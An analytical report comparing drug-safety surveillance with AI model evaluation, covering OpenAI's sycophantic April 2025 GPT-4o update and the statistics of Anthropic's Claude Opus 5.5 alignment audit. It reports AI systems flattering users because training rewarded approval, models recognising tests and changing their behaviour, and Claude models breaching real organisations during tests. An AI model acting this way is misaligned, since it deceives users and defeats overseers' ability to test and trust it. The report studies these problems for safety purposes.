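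### Finding a signal among the reports

With so many reports, staff need a way to decide which ones to read first. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) proposed a simple calculation that compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a given harm with the share for other drugs. They developed it on Yellow Card data.

Suppose a database holds 200 reports about a new drug, and eight of them mention liver failure. It also holds 100,000 reports about other drugs, and 500 of those mention liver failure.

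| | Liver failure | Anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 8 | b = 192 | 200 |
| Other drugs | c = 500 | d = 99,500 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is

PRR = (a/(a + b)) / (c/(c + d)) = (8/200) / (500/100,000) = 0.04/0.005 = 8

Liver failure appears in 4% of the new drug's 200 reports and 0.5% of reports on the other drugs, an eightfold difference. At the other drugs' rate, about one of the 200 reports would mention it.

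Evans and colleagues treated a result as a signal if it had at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts depart from those expected by chance, and 4 is close to the usual cutoff for significance at the 5% level. In the example it is about 48, and the drug meets all three conditions.

They then tried the method on 15 newly marketed drugs, chosen because they had the most reports, and found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, which suggests the method can find real harms. Another 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease. For example, a harmless arthritis drug for older people will get more reports of heart attacks than an acne cream. The remaining 17% needed further evaluation. That is about 82 signals, or between five and six per drug, which a small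 team can investigate.

### Why a signal is not a rate

The calculation does not use the number of people who took the drug, so the ratio is 8 whether the eight liver failures were among 10,000 people or 10 million. Eight would be a disaster among 10,000 people but might be fewer than expected by chance among 10 million.

Doctors and patients also don't report most harms. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies in which researchers had looked intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions had not been reported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

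Multiplying the number of reports by a fixed factor would not correct for underreporting, because the share of cases that go unreported varies too much. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study that found doctors had reported only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. At one Australian hospital, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions to drugs. At those two rates, eight reports could mean about 11 cases or about 200.

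Under-reporting distorts the ratio when people report one drug or one harm more readily than another. If doctors reported one liver failure in ten for every drug, the new drug's share and the others' would fall together, leaving the ratio about the same. But if a newspaper covers the new drug's liver failures and doctors start reporting four times as many of them, the drug will have 32 such reports out of 224. Its ratio will rise from 8 to about 29, though the drug is no more dangerous than before.

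The ratio can also fall because of reports unrelated to the liver. If the new drug causes a harmless rash and patients send in 1,800 reports of it, the eight liver failures make up only 0.4% of the drug's 2,000 reports. The ratio drops to 0.8 and the signal disappears, even though the number of liver failures hasn't changed.

The FDA now publishes reports as they arrive instead of every quarter, which could worsen the effect of publicity. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, says in Al-Faruque's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems* (2026) that raw reports are inaccurate and that people will draw wrong conclusions from them. In *FDA AEMS*, Reed Smith expects expert witnesses for people suing drug companies to use the new system too. Lawsuits bring publicity, which brings more reports. However, outsiders had to wait years for the rofecoxib data, and they can now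 look for a pattern without waiting for the FDA to post it. Publication seems worth the risk if readers treat a cluster of reports as a reason to look further.

Each quarter, the FDA lists signals it has found itself in *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* and warns that a listing does not mean the drug has the risk. Staff then evaluate each signal and either decide that no action is needed or change the label, restrict the drug, take it off the market or gather more data.

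### Which harms people report

A doctor reports a harm only after connecting it with the drug. Connecting them is easiest when the harm is rare without the drug, looks striking and follows soon after the first dose. The bowel obstructions from RotaShield had all three features to some degree, as do severe liver injury and sudden skin reactions.

Doctors are much less likely to report a harm when a drug makes a common illness somewhat more common, as rofecoxib did with heart attacks. Delayed harms are also harder to recognize, because a patient who develops cancer five years after treatment may have a different doctor who doesn't know about the earlier prescription. Even a delay of months can slow recognition, as it did with thalidomide, because a mother who took a few pills early in pregnancy might not have remembered them at the birth.

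### Sentinel and the missing number of users

Measuring a rate of harm requires counting both the harms and the people who took the drug. A 2007 US law required the FDA to build a system that could count both, and the agency launched the Sentinel Initiative in May 2008. After a pilot phase, the FDA opened the full system in February 2016.

Sentinel uses records that insurers and health systems already keep. An insurer that pays for a prescription knows who received the drug and when, and it also gets a bill if that person later goes to hospital. The organisations put their records in a common format so that the FDA can run the same program on all of them. Staff might compare how many of 200,000 new users of a drug and 200,000 new users of an alternative entered hospital with liver failure within six months. If the counts were 40 and 10, the rates would be 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 20,000, and staff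 could find that difference even if no doctor had suspected the drug.

The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) reports that, as of April 2024, the database held more than 1.3 billion person-years of data under 371 million patient identifiers and was still collecting data on 128.7 million people. There are more identifiers than Americans, probably because people who change insurers receive a new one. Each identifier covers about three and a half years on average, which is long enough to study a liver injury that develops within months but often too short to study a cancer that develops slowly.

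Between 2022 and 2024, FDA staff used Sentinel to examine 11 signals that had emerged after approval. One began with a published report about an infant whose blood sugar had fallen dangerously during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker. Staff used the database to find out how often children took beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar fell too low, and the FDA then changed the labels. The agency also studied serious infections in people taking ustekinumab for Crohn's disease and decided that no action was needed.

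Sentinel has been less productive when staff search for harms that nobody suspects. In these searches, they compare many possible outcomes at once among users of a widely used new drug. The FDA says they have done this for eight products. The Sentinel Operations Center reports two statistically significant alerts, both of which the FDA closed without a full evaluation. Most of the results matched what the trials had already shown, which is mildly reassuring about those drugs. It also means Sentinel has so far been more useful for checking suspicions than for raising them, and suspicions still commonly start with a doctor's report.

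Surveillance after approval often cannot assess even a harm that regulators already suspect. Between 2016 and 2021, the FDA judged its core surveillance system insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns, or 59.6% (Sentinel System slides, 2024). A common reason was a lack of clinical detail. For example, an insurance bill may record a hospital stay for liver disease but not the patient's bilirubin level, and insurers have little reason to record whether a patient smokes. The FDA has responded by linking bills to medical records for more than 20 million people. This should help, though the linked data cover far fewer patients than the main database.

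New drugs are also hard to study until enough people have taken them. At approval, the FDA planned Sentinel studies for 12 drugs that it was monitoring from 2022 to 2024. For seven of them, staff were still waiting to see whether enough people would use the drug to make a study possible.

### What the 2007 law lets the FDA order

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, signed on 27 September 2007, gave the FDA stronger powers than it had during the argument over rofecoxib. The agency can now order a company to study a serious risk after approval. It can also require a label change or a plan that restricts how doctors prescribe and pharmacies dispense a drug. For clozapine, an antipsychotic that can destroy white blood cells, the plan involved regular blood counts and a record of the results. The FDA ended that programme in June 2025, after reviewing Sentinel data on how doctors followed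 the rules.

By law, the FDA can demand a study only after deciding that spontaneous reports and Sentinel will not answer the question. It can demand a clinical trial only if it also decides that a study without random assignment would not be enough. These rules save companies money and spare patients unnecessary trials, but records can leave doubt about a harm like rofecoxib's for years.

Required studies often run late. In the 2024 fiscal year, 1,147 of 1,636 open requirements (70%) were on schedule, according to RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*. For the other 30%, the company had missed at least one date in the original timetable. Of the studies that companies had agreed to voluntarily, 80% were on schedule. A study whose start date has not yet arrived can count as on schedule without having enrolled anyone, so the 70% is a poor measure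 of how many questions have been answered.

Companies also have to send the FDA a yearly progress report. CenterWatch's *Nearly One-Quarter of Postmarket Trial Reports Were Late or Not Filed* counted 707 reports due in fiscal 2020, of which 94 were late and 76 were never filed. A late report doesn't prove that the study is late, but it makes a delay harder for the FDA to notice.

Delays in required post-approval studies matter more when a drug reaches the market on less evidence. Faster approval routes often accept fewer and shorter trials, and *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes the FDA shifting towards gathering evidence throughout a drug's life. Patients keep taking the drug while a study is delayed, so a year's delay exposes them for another year to whatever risk the study was meant to measure.

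### How often a later harm turns up

Nicholas Downing, a doctor at Brigham and Women's Hospital, and his colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings and safety communications, in which the FDA alerts doctors and the public to a risk. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% of the drugs had at least one of these events, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). There were 123 events in total, including 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

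Most of these drugs stayed on the market because they were still useful, although the new information changed who should take them or how doctors should monitor patients. Safety events were more common for drugs made from living cells or organisms, psychiatric drugs and drugs that received accelerated approval, a faster route that usually relies on an early measure of benefit. They were also more common for drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline, as Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*. Hurried reviewers might miss more, but difficult drugs might also take longer to review and be riskier.

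A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, covers 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) later had a safety action, at a median of 2.2 years. That rate is much higher than Downing's, but it includes new entries in the ordinary warnings section of the label, which 33 of the drugs had and Downing's team did not count. Only six drugs got a boxed warning, four were the subject of a safety communication, and two left the market for safety reasons, so at most 12 of the 52 (23%) had an event by Downing's definition. The shorter median time is also hard to compare, because researchers had followed the newest drugs for only a few years and could not yet have seen their late harms.

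An older study cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* estimated that a drug had a 20% chance of getting a new boxed warning or being withdrawn over 25 years. Half of the new boxed warnings came within seven years. The definitions differ again, but all three counts show that serious new information about an approved drug is common and often takes years to arrive.

According to Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*, Downing took the number of new risks as a sign that the FDA was watching drugs seriously after approval, but he also pointed out that many patients had taken the drugs before the risks became clear. Both points are right, because each event means that the evidence at approval had missed or underestimated a risk that someone found later. The count alone cannot show how well surveillance works, since a country with no surveillance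 would record no events. For the same reason, some of the 68% of drugs without an event may have serious harms, like rofecoxib's, that nobody has yet looked for in the right way.

### What the system depends on

A report of harm is useful only if it identifies the product. A medicine's package carries a name and a batch number, and the active ingredient stays the same for years, so doctors in Leeds and Ohio can report on the same drug. AI developers can change a model without changing its name, and a user who reports a harm may not know which version was running. Combining such reports would require recording the model version for each one.

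Someone also has to recognise the harm and know where to report it. Doctors learn to do this and can compare many patients, yet most harms still go unreported. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that found a strong link between under-reporting and what health professionals know and think about reporting. Most people who use an AI model see only their own conversations and have nobody like a doctor to notice when several users have the same problem. AI incident reporting would have to make up for this.

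AI developers may have an advantage in counting users. The FDA needed a law, eight years of preparation and the records of many insurers to learn how many people were taking a drug. A developer that runs its own model can count users and conversations directly. It could in principle calculate how often a harm occurs, if the harm is visible in the conversation and the developer looks for it. Outsiders could check the figure only with access to the same records.

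Someone also has to act on the harms that surveillance finds. The FDA can change a label or order a study even if the company objects, and the company has a reason to cooperate because it wants to keep selling the drug. Without such an authority, the company whose product caused the signal decides whether to act on it.

Surveillance also depends on people being able to bear the harm while cases accumulate. Under the rule that Evans and colleagues used, a signal needs at least three reports. If 85% of cases go unreported, about 20 people will have been injured by the time the third report arrives. If the harm affects 1 in 10,000 users, about 200,000 people will have taken the drug by then. If 94% of cases go unreported, which is the median for all reactions, about 50 people will have been injured and 500,000 exposed. Regulators accept this for medicines because each injury affects one patient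 and doctors can stop prescribing the drug. If a single case could injure thousands of people, or if nobody could withdraw the product afterwards, the first report would come too late, and the developer would have to rule out the harm before release.

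## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a harm nobody was measuring

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. It also fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Users complained at once, and OpenAI restored the previous version within days. The update had passed the company's tests because none of them measured sycophancy, not because the fault was rare or slow to appear.

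### How user approval entered the training

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trains such updates. The model first learns to imitate good responses, then writes its own. Several reward signals score these responses, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

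The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, gave the simpler explanation that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

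An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal makes up 80% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.58. If the two signals count equally, the honest answer scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.70. Training then makes flattery more likely, even though the primary signal still scores the honest answer higher.

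### What the checks found

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times report, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of the update, tried a handful on users, and released the one known internally as HH.

| Check before release | What it covered | Result for the April update |
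|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared tests of maths, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best-scoring candidates |
| Expert spot checks | Long conversations between staff and the model | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| A/B test, which compares versions on a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, usage | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |

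The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. Even in OpenAI's version, managers knew that experienced testers were uneasy. They had to choose between those impressions and good scores, and they launched because users in the A/B test had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

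The company's rules made that choice easier. Bad results on some safety tests could block a launch, but OpenAI used its tests of deception and hallucination (confident false statements) mainly to track progress. It was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made this part of the release process. A tester who thought the model was too flattering could not cite a failed test as evidence.

### Why a larger trial would not have helped

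Larger RotaShield trials would have been more likely to reveal the vaccine's harm, but a larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the update. The test measured approval, which flattery tends to raise, so it counted the harm as a benefit. A trial of an addictive painkiller would have the same flaw if investigators asked only whether patients felt better and wanted to continue.

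The A/B test was also a poor check on the training, because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If training teaches a model to please users at the expense of honesty, the model will score well on a test of whether it pleases users. Detecting this problem requires a different measure, such as whether the model corrects a user who is plainly wrong.

OpenAI could have included such a measure. Its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, point to a wider gap, citing a finding that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people and models interact. They also argue that developers have trouble deciding what to measure because people can use these systems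 for almost anything. That is a fair explanation for some missing tests, but a weak one for the lack of a sycophancy test, since OpenAI had already named the fault in its rules.

### Withdrawal in days

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough complaints and internal data to conclude that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, whereas RotaShield was withdrawn 14 months after licensing, troglitazone after just over three years and rofecoxib after more than five.

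Users could recognise the flattery in a single conversation, while a patient cannot tell from one heart attack that a drug raises the risk. OpenAI could also replace the model on its own computers, without having to reach pharmacies and patients as a drug company does. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so the update probably reached more people in those few days than the 80 million who took rofecoxib in five years.

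OpenAI withdrew the worst version within days but left a milder form of the fault in place for months. The version it restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too flattering. In March, he and other leaders had received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the model's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI released a less validating default model, GPT-5, in August.

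After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also planned trials with volunteers before some releases and said it would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. These changes address the lack of a test for sycophancy, though OpenAI still decides what counts as a reason to stop a launch. Commercial pressure also remained. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT's head told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and shared a link to a goal of raising daily users by 5%.

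### Counting users in distress

Users could see the flattery they complained about in April, but it is much harder to find out whether a sycophantic chatbot makes vulnerable people ill. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts from users and people close to them, and 32.4% mentioned earlier mental illness. Like spontaneous reports about a drug, such accounts can reveal a possible harm but not how common it is.

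Timing is weak evidence as well. The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks* reports that psychiatrist Søren Østergaard received a wave of emails from affected users and families, and that he pointed to the April update as a turning point. The update may have harmed some of these people, but it was live for only a few days, and news coverage could also have led people to link older problems to the chatbot.

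OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the first company estimates in this debate for which the total number of users is known. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Times reports 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

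OpenAI warned that its detection system flags some people by mistake. Even a tiny error rate matters when real cases are rare. Suppose 500 of a million users have signs of psychosis or mania. A system that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags three in every 10,000 other users would flag 400 people correctly and about 300 by mistake. The total would be about 700, or 0.07% of users, but over 40% of those flags would be false alarms.

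Even a perfect count would not show how many of these emergencies ChatGPT caused, because, like heart attacks in people taking rofecoxib, they also happen without the product. If 0.05% of similar people who don't use ChatGPT showed the same signs each week, the excess among users would be 0.02%, or 160,000 people, but if the background rate were 0.07%, there would be no excess. Even a real excess could arise because people in distress turn to a chatbot for help. OpenAI cannot find the background rate with the same method, because people who don't use ChatGPT have no conversations for it to search.

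But OpenAI could compare versions. An A/B test normally assigns users at random, so the groups should have similar health at the start. If 0.07% of users on one version show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, a test with about 34,000 users per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Detecting a 20% rise would take about 620,000 per group, a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. Such a test could show that one version was worse than another, but not that either was safer than no chatbot. A one-week test would also miss slower harm, and a version that encouraged people to confide more might reveal existing illness without causing any.

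### Comparing users with other people

*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) is one of the better attempts at a comparison. It used survey data to imitate a randomised trial, a method called target trial emulation. It grouped American adults by how often they used generative AI at the start, weighted the data to make the groups more alike, and compared their later symptoms of depression. An earlier survey, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, had found somewhat more depression among users, but it measured use and symptoms at the same time, so it could not show whether AI use had led to depression or the other way round.

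In the newer study, people who used AI at least several times a week scored 0.18 points lower at follow-up on a 27-point depression scale than people who used it less often or not at all. The confidence interval ran from 0.94 points lower to 0.59 points higher. This is good evidence against a large average effect on depression, if the weighting removed the important differences between the groups.

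The study is much weaker evidence about rare, severe harm. If one frequent user in a thousand went from no symptoms to the maximum score, the average would rise by only 0.027 points. Only 16.3% of the 19,099 initial participants returned, and those who became seriously ill may have been less likely to return. If frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, there were about 470 of them, too few to expect even one case of a 1-in-1,000 harm. The study did not measure psychosis, and its data end in January 2025, before the sycophantic updates.

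Hospital records cover the severe cases better. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at one American medical centre and found 28 (0.013%) whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. For 17 of the 28, it was their first psychotic episode, a larger share than among other patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. But the study did not compare chatbot users with non-users, so it could not show whether users were more likely to become psychotic, and the researchers say their design cannot establish causation.

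Of the 28 cases, 24 came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. That period covers about 57% of the months Bergson and colleagues searched, so an even spread would put about 16 cases there. Growing use of chatbots, or doctors asking about them more often, could explain the difference as easily as the model could. Bergson and colleagues also say that their 0.013% is in line with OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. That agreement means little, because their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users or messages in ordinary use.

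A Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Aarhus University's *New research* reports 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health. These findings make it plausible that chatbots worsen some people's illness, but nobody yet has a reliable estimate of how many people are affected.

### One name, several models

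An old drug trial stays relevant because the drug's active ingredient does not change. But OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the same name.

GPT-5 shows more clearly how much a model can change between versions. OpenAI used automated grading to test two versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. The August 2025 version responded as the company wanted in 27% of cases, and the October version, also called GPT-5, did so in 92%. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to go wrong, so these figures do not describe ordinary use. It had also used the same definitions of good behaviour to train the new version and to grade it, which may have inflated the gain. It estimated that undesirable responses to difficult mental health conversations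 fell by 65% in actual use. Even so, anyone who relied on the August result in October would have been badly wrong about the model.

A developer can safely reuse a test result when the model, its system prompt and features such as memory have not changed since the test, and people use the model in similar ways. The system prompt matters because OpenAI changed it on the Sunday night to reduce the flattery, before it had replaced the model. Usage matters because OpenAI said that far more people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice within about a year, so a test built around older uses could become outdated even if the model never changed.

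After an update, the developer has to show that the old result still applies. Testing each change separately is not enough, since the changes in the April update had looked good separately. The developer could run part of the old test on the finished model, or replay past conversations through it. But a short retest gives limited assurance. If the old version had no failures in 3,000 independent tests and the new one has none in 300, the rule of three puts the new version's failure rate below 1 in 100. The developer can claim the old version's limit of 1 in 1,000 only with other evidence that the two versions behave alike.

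Developers should take bad test results into account for longer than good ones. If an earlier version of a model encouraged delusions, the developer has reason to test every later version for the same fault, and to assume it is still there until those tests suggest otherwise.

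## The Claude Opus 5.5 alignment audit read as a drug trial

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, a language model for long coding and office tasks. In its system card, Anthropic concluded that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". A model is misaligned if it has goals or behaviour that its developer did not intend. The main alignment test used about 2,000 simulated situations, slightly more than the number of patients in the trials of a typical new drug. But we can learn much less from 2,000 tests of one model than from 2,000 patients, especially if the model can recognise a test.

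### What Anthropic tested and found

In the automated behavioural audit, software puts the model through simulated situations and scores what it does. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls this the company's most comprehensive alignment test and mentions "thousands of simulated scenarios". Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, puts the number at roughly 2,000. Anthropic also broadened its alignment tests to cover longer tasks, situations modelled on real incidents, and impossible tasks, which can show whether a model admits it failed or fakes a result.

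Opus 5.5 got the best audit scores of any model Anthropic had tested, and Franzen reports that it beat recent Claude models on nearly every measure. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 was much less likely than those models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it was given.

Some results outside the alignment assessment were worse. When Anthropic tested models as agents, without the extra safeguards it uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In longer conversations, it also did worse on requests about surveillance and influence operations. These tests concern misuse by people, so they don't contradict the alignment verdict. But someone who reads only that verdict will miss these results, as someone who read only the saxagliptin trial's main outcome would have missed the heart failure.

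A drug trial report would replace "much less likely" with the number of events and subjects in each group and a confidence interval for the difference. This matters because a fall from 10% to 2% and a fall from 0.1% to 0.02% are both fivefold improvements, but the first leaves a hundred times as many failures.

An audit's denominator should include only scenarios in which the failure could have occurred. A scenario about medical advice, for example, may give the model no chance to delete a file. If 200 of 2,000 scenarios offered that chance and the model deleted nothing, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 1.5%, not the 0.15% obtained by counting all 2,000. If the graders catch only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 3%.

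Anthropic ran the audit on its own model. Two outside organisations, Frontier Design and METR, also tested Opus 5.5 before release. METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, using five tasks and ten business days of access, but says it did not try to assess alignment. Anthropic did not pay for the work but could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

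Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to distrust companies that evaluate their own work, and that independent auditors should see non-public information. The rofecoxib case supports their argument, because Merck's publications left out deaths that outsiders found only through lawsuits.

### What "low" risk means

The verdict is about the risk of a catastrophe, not how often the model misbehaves. The system card takes it from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which bases it on eight claims. One is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that pervasively affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the models in question, and the alignment assessment. Other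 claims are that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage.

So the audit supports only part of the argument. Drug regulators don't rely on trial results alone either, and it would be odd to ignore other evidence about a model. But using other evidence alongside the audit makes it hard to tell how bad an audit result would have to be before "low" became "moderate".

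Incidents during testing have already led Anthropic to raise its assessment of alignment risk once. In July, Anthropic described the risk from an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as "very low". At the end of that month, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk "low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

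Anthropic again described alignment risk as "low" for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agreed, but worried that because Anthropic describes each model's risk as a change from the last one, it could keep making the same argument after it stopped being credible, as long as each change looked small. On biological and cyber risks, thezvi also wants to know which results would have changed Anthropic's mind. Makers of diabetes drugs knew in advance which results would count against a drug, because the FDA had set risk margins.

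### Why 2,000 runs may count as 190

Suppose a model doesn't fail in any of an audit's 2,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.15% with 95% confidence, so 10 million conversations would include at most 15,000 failures.

Now suppose the auditors wrote only 100 scenarios and ran each one 20 times. Runs of the same scenario tend to end alike. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, r, which is 0 if two runs of one scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always have the same result. For n runs in groups of m, the effective sample size is

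n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of a sum. If m results are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum is m times the variance of one result. If every pair has correlation r, each result also shares some of its variation with the m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the sum by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 10.5. The 2,000 runs then provide as much information as about 190 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 1.6%.

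| Hypothetical audit with no failures | Correlation | Effective sample | Upper limit | Failures allowed in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 scenarios, one run each | none | 2,000 | 0.15% | 15,000 |
| 100 scenarios, 20 runs each | 0.1 | 690 | 0.43% | 43,000 |
| 100 scenarios, 20 runs each | 0.5 | 190 | 1.6% | 160,000 |
| 100 scenarios, 20 runs each | 1 | 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
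| 100 scenarios, 200 runs each | 0.5 | 199 | 1.5% | 150,000 |

By this formula, running the same scenarios ten times as often hardly lowers the limit, while writing more scenarios lowers it a lot. But the formula is meant for averages and is only a rough guide when the failure count is zero. If failure rates vary between scenarios according to a beta distribution, a common assumption, the limit in the third row is about 0.8%, which is still more than five times the limit for independent runs. Extra repeats then help somewhat more than the table suggests.

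Auditors also can't estimate the correlation from an audit without failures, because every run has the same result. They would need data from a model that did fail, such as an older version. In *Post-Audit Mirage*, Behera and Payal (2026) avoid the problem in their experiments on AI agents by taking the strictest view and counting all 20 simulations of each case as one observation.

Patients differ in their genes, age, diet and other illnesses, so one patient's reaction to a drug usually doesn't affect whether the next patient reacts. Copies of Opus 5.5 all have the same weights, the numbers set by training. Two copies given the same input respond differently only because the model picks its words partly at random. If an unusual error message leads one copy to delete a user's files, it will probably lead many others to do so. Running the same scenario 20 times is therefore much like measuring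 one patient 20 times.

The same dependence affects what happens after release. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 10,000 failures in 10 million conversations. Those failures could be unrelated and spread out, or they could all happen in one morning, when a popular program starts producing that error message and 10,000 users lose their files.

If Anthropic's roughly 2,000 scenarios are truly different from each other, its audit is closer to the first row of the table than to the third. But scenarios may share an author, a template or a fictional company, which would make their results correlated too.

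The value of a large sample depends on the kind of misalignment. A handful of runs would expose a model that behaves badly in most situations, unless it concealed its behaviour, so 2,000 runs add little for detecting such a model. The number of different scenarios matters for misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and the risk report covers this kind in a separate claim. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that it may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

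### When the model recognises the test

The rule of three also assumes that test conversations resemble real ones. Evaluation awareness can undermine this assumption even when there are many varied scenarios, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often this happens. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

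If Anthropic made one transcript for each of 2,000 scenarios, 36% would be 720 transcripts. If an auditor found no failures, discarding those 720 would leave 1,280 and raise the limit modestly, from 0.15% to 0.23%. The increase would be larger in the hypothetical audit of 100 scenarios with 20 runs each. Discarding 36 scenarios recognisable as tests would leave an effective sample of about 122 and a limit of 2.5%. In both cases, the auditor would have to trust the readings of the model's internal activity to identify every transcript that awareness had affected.

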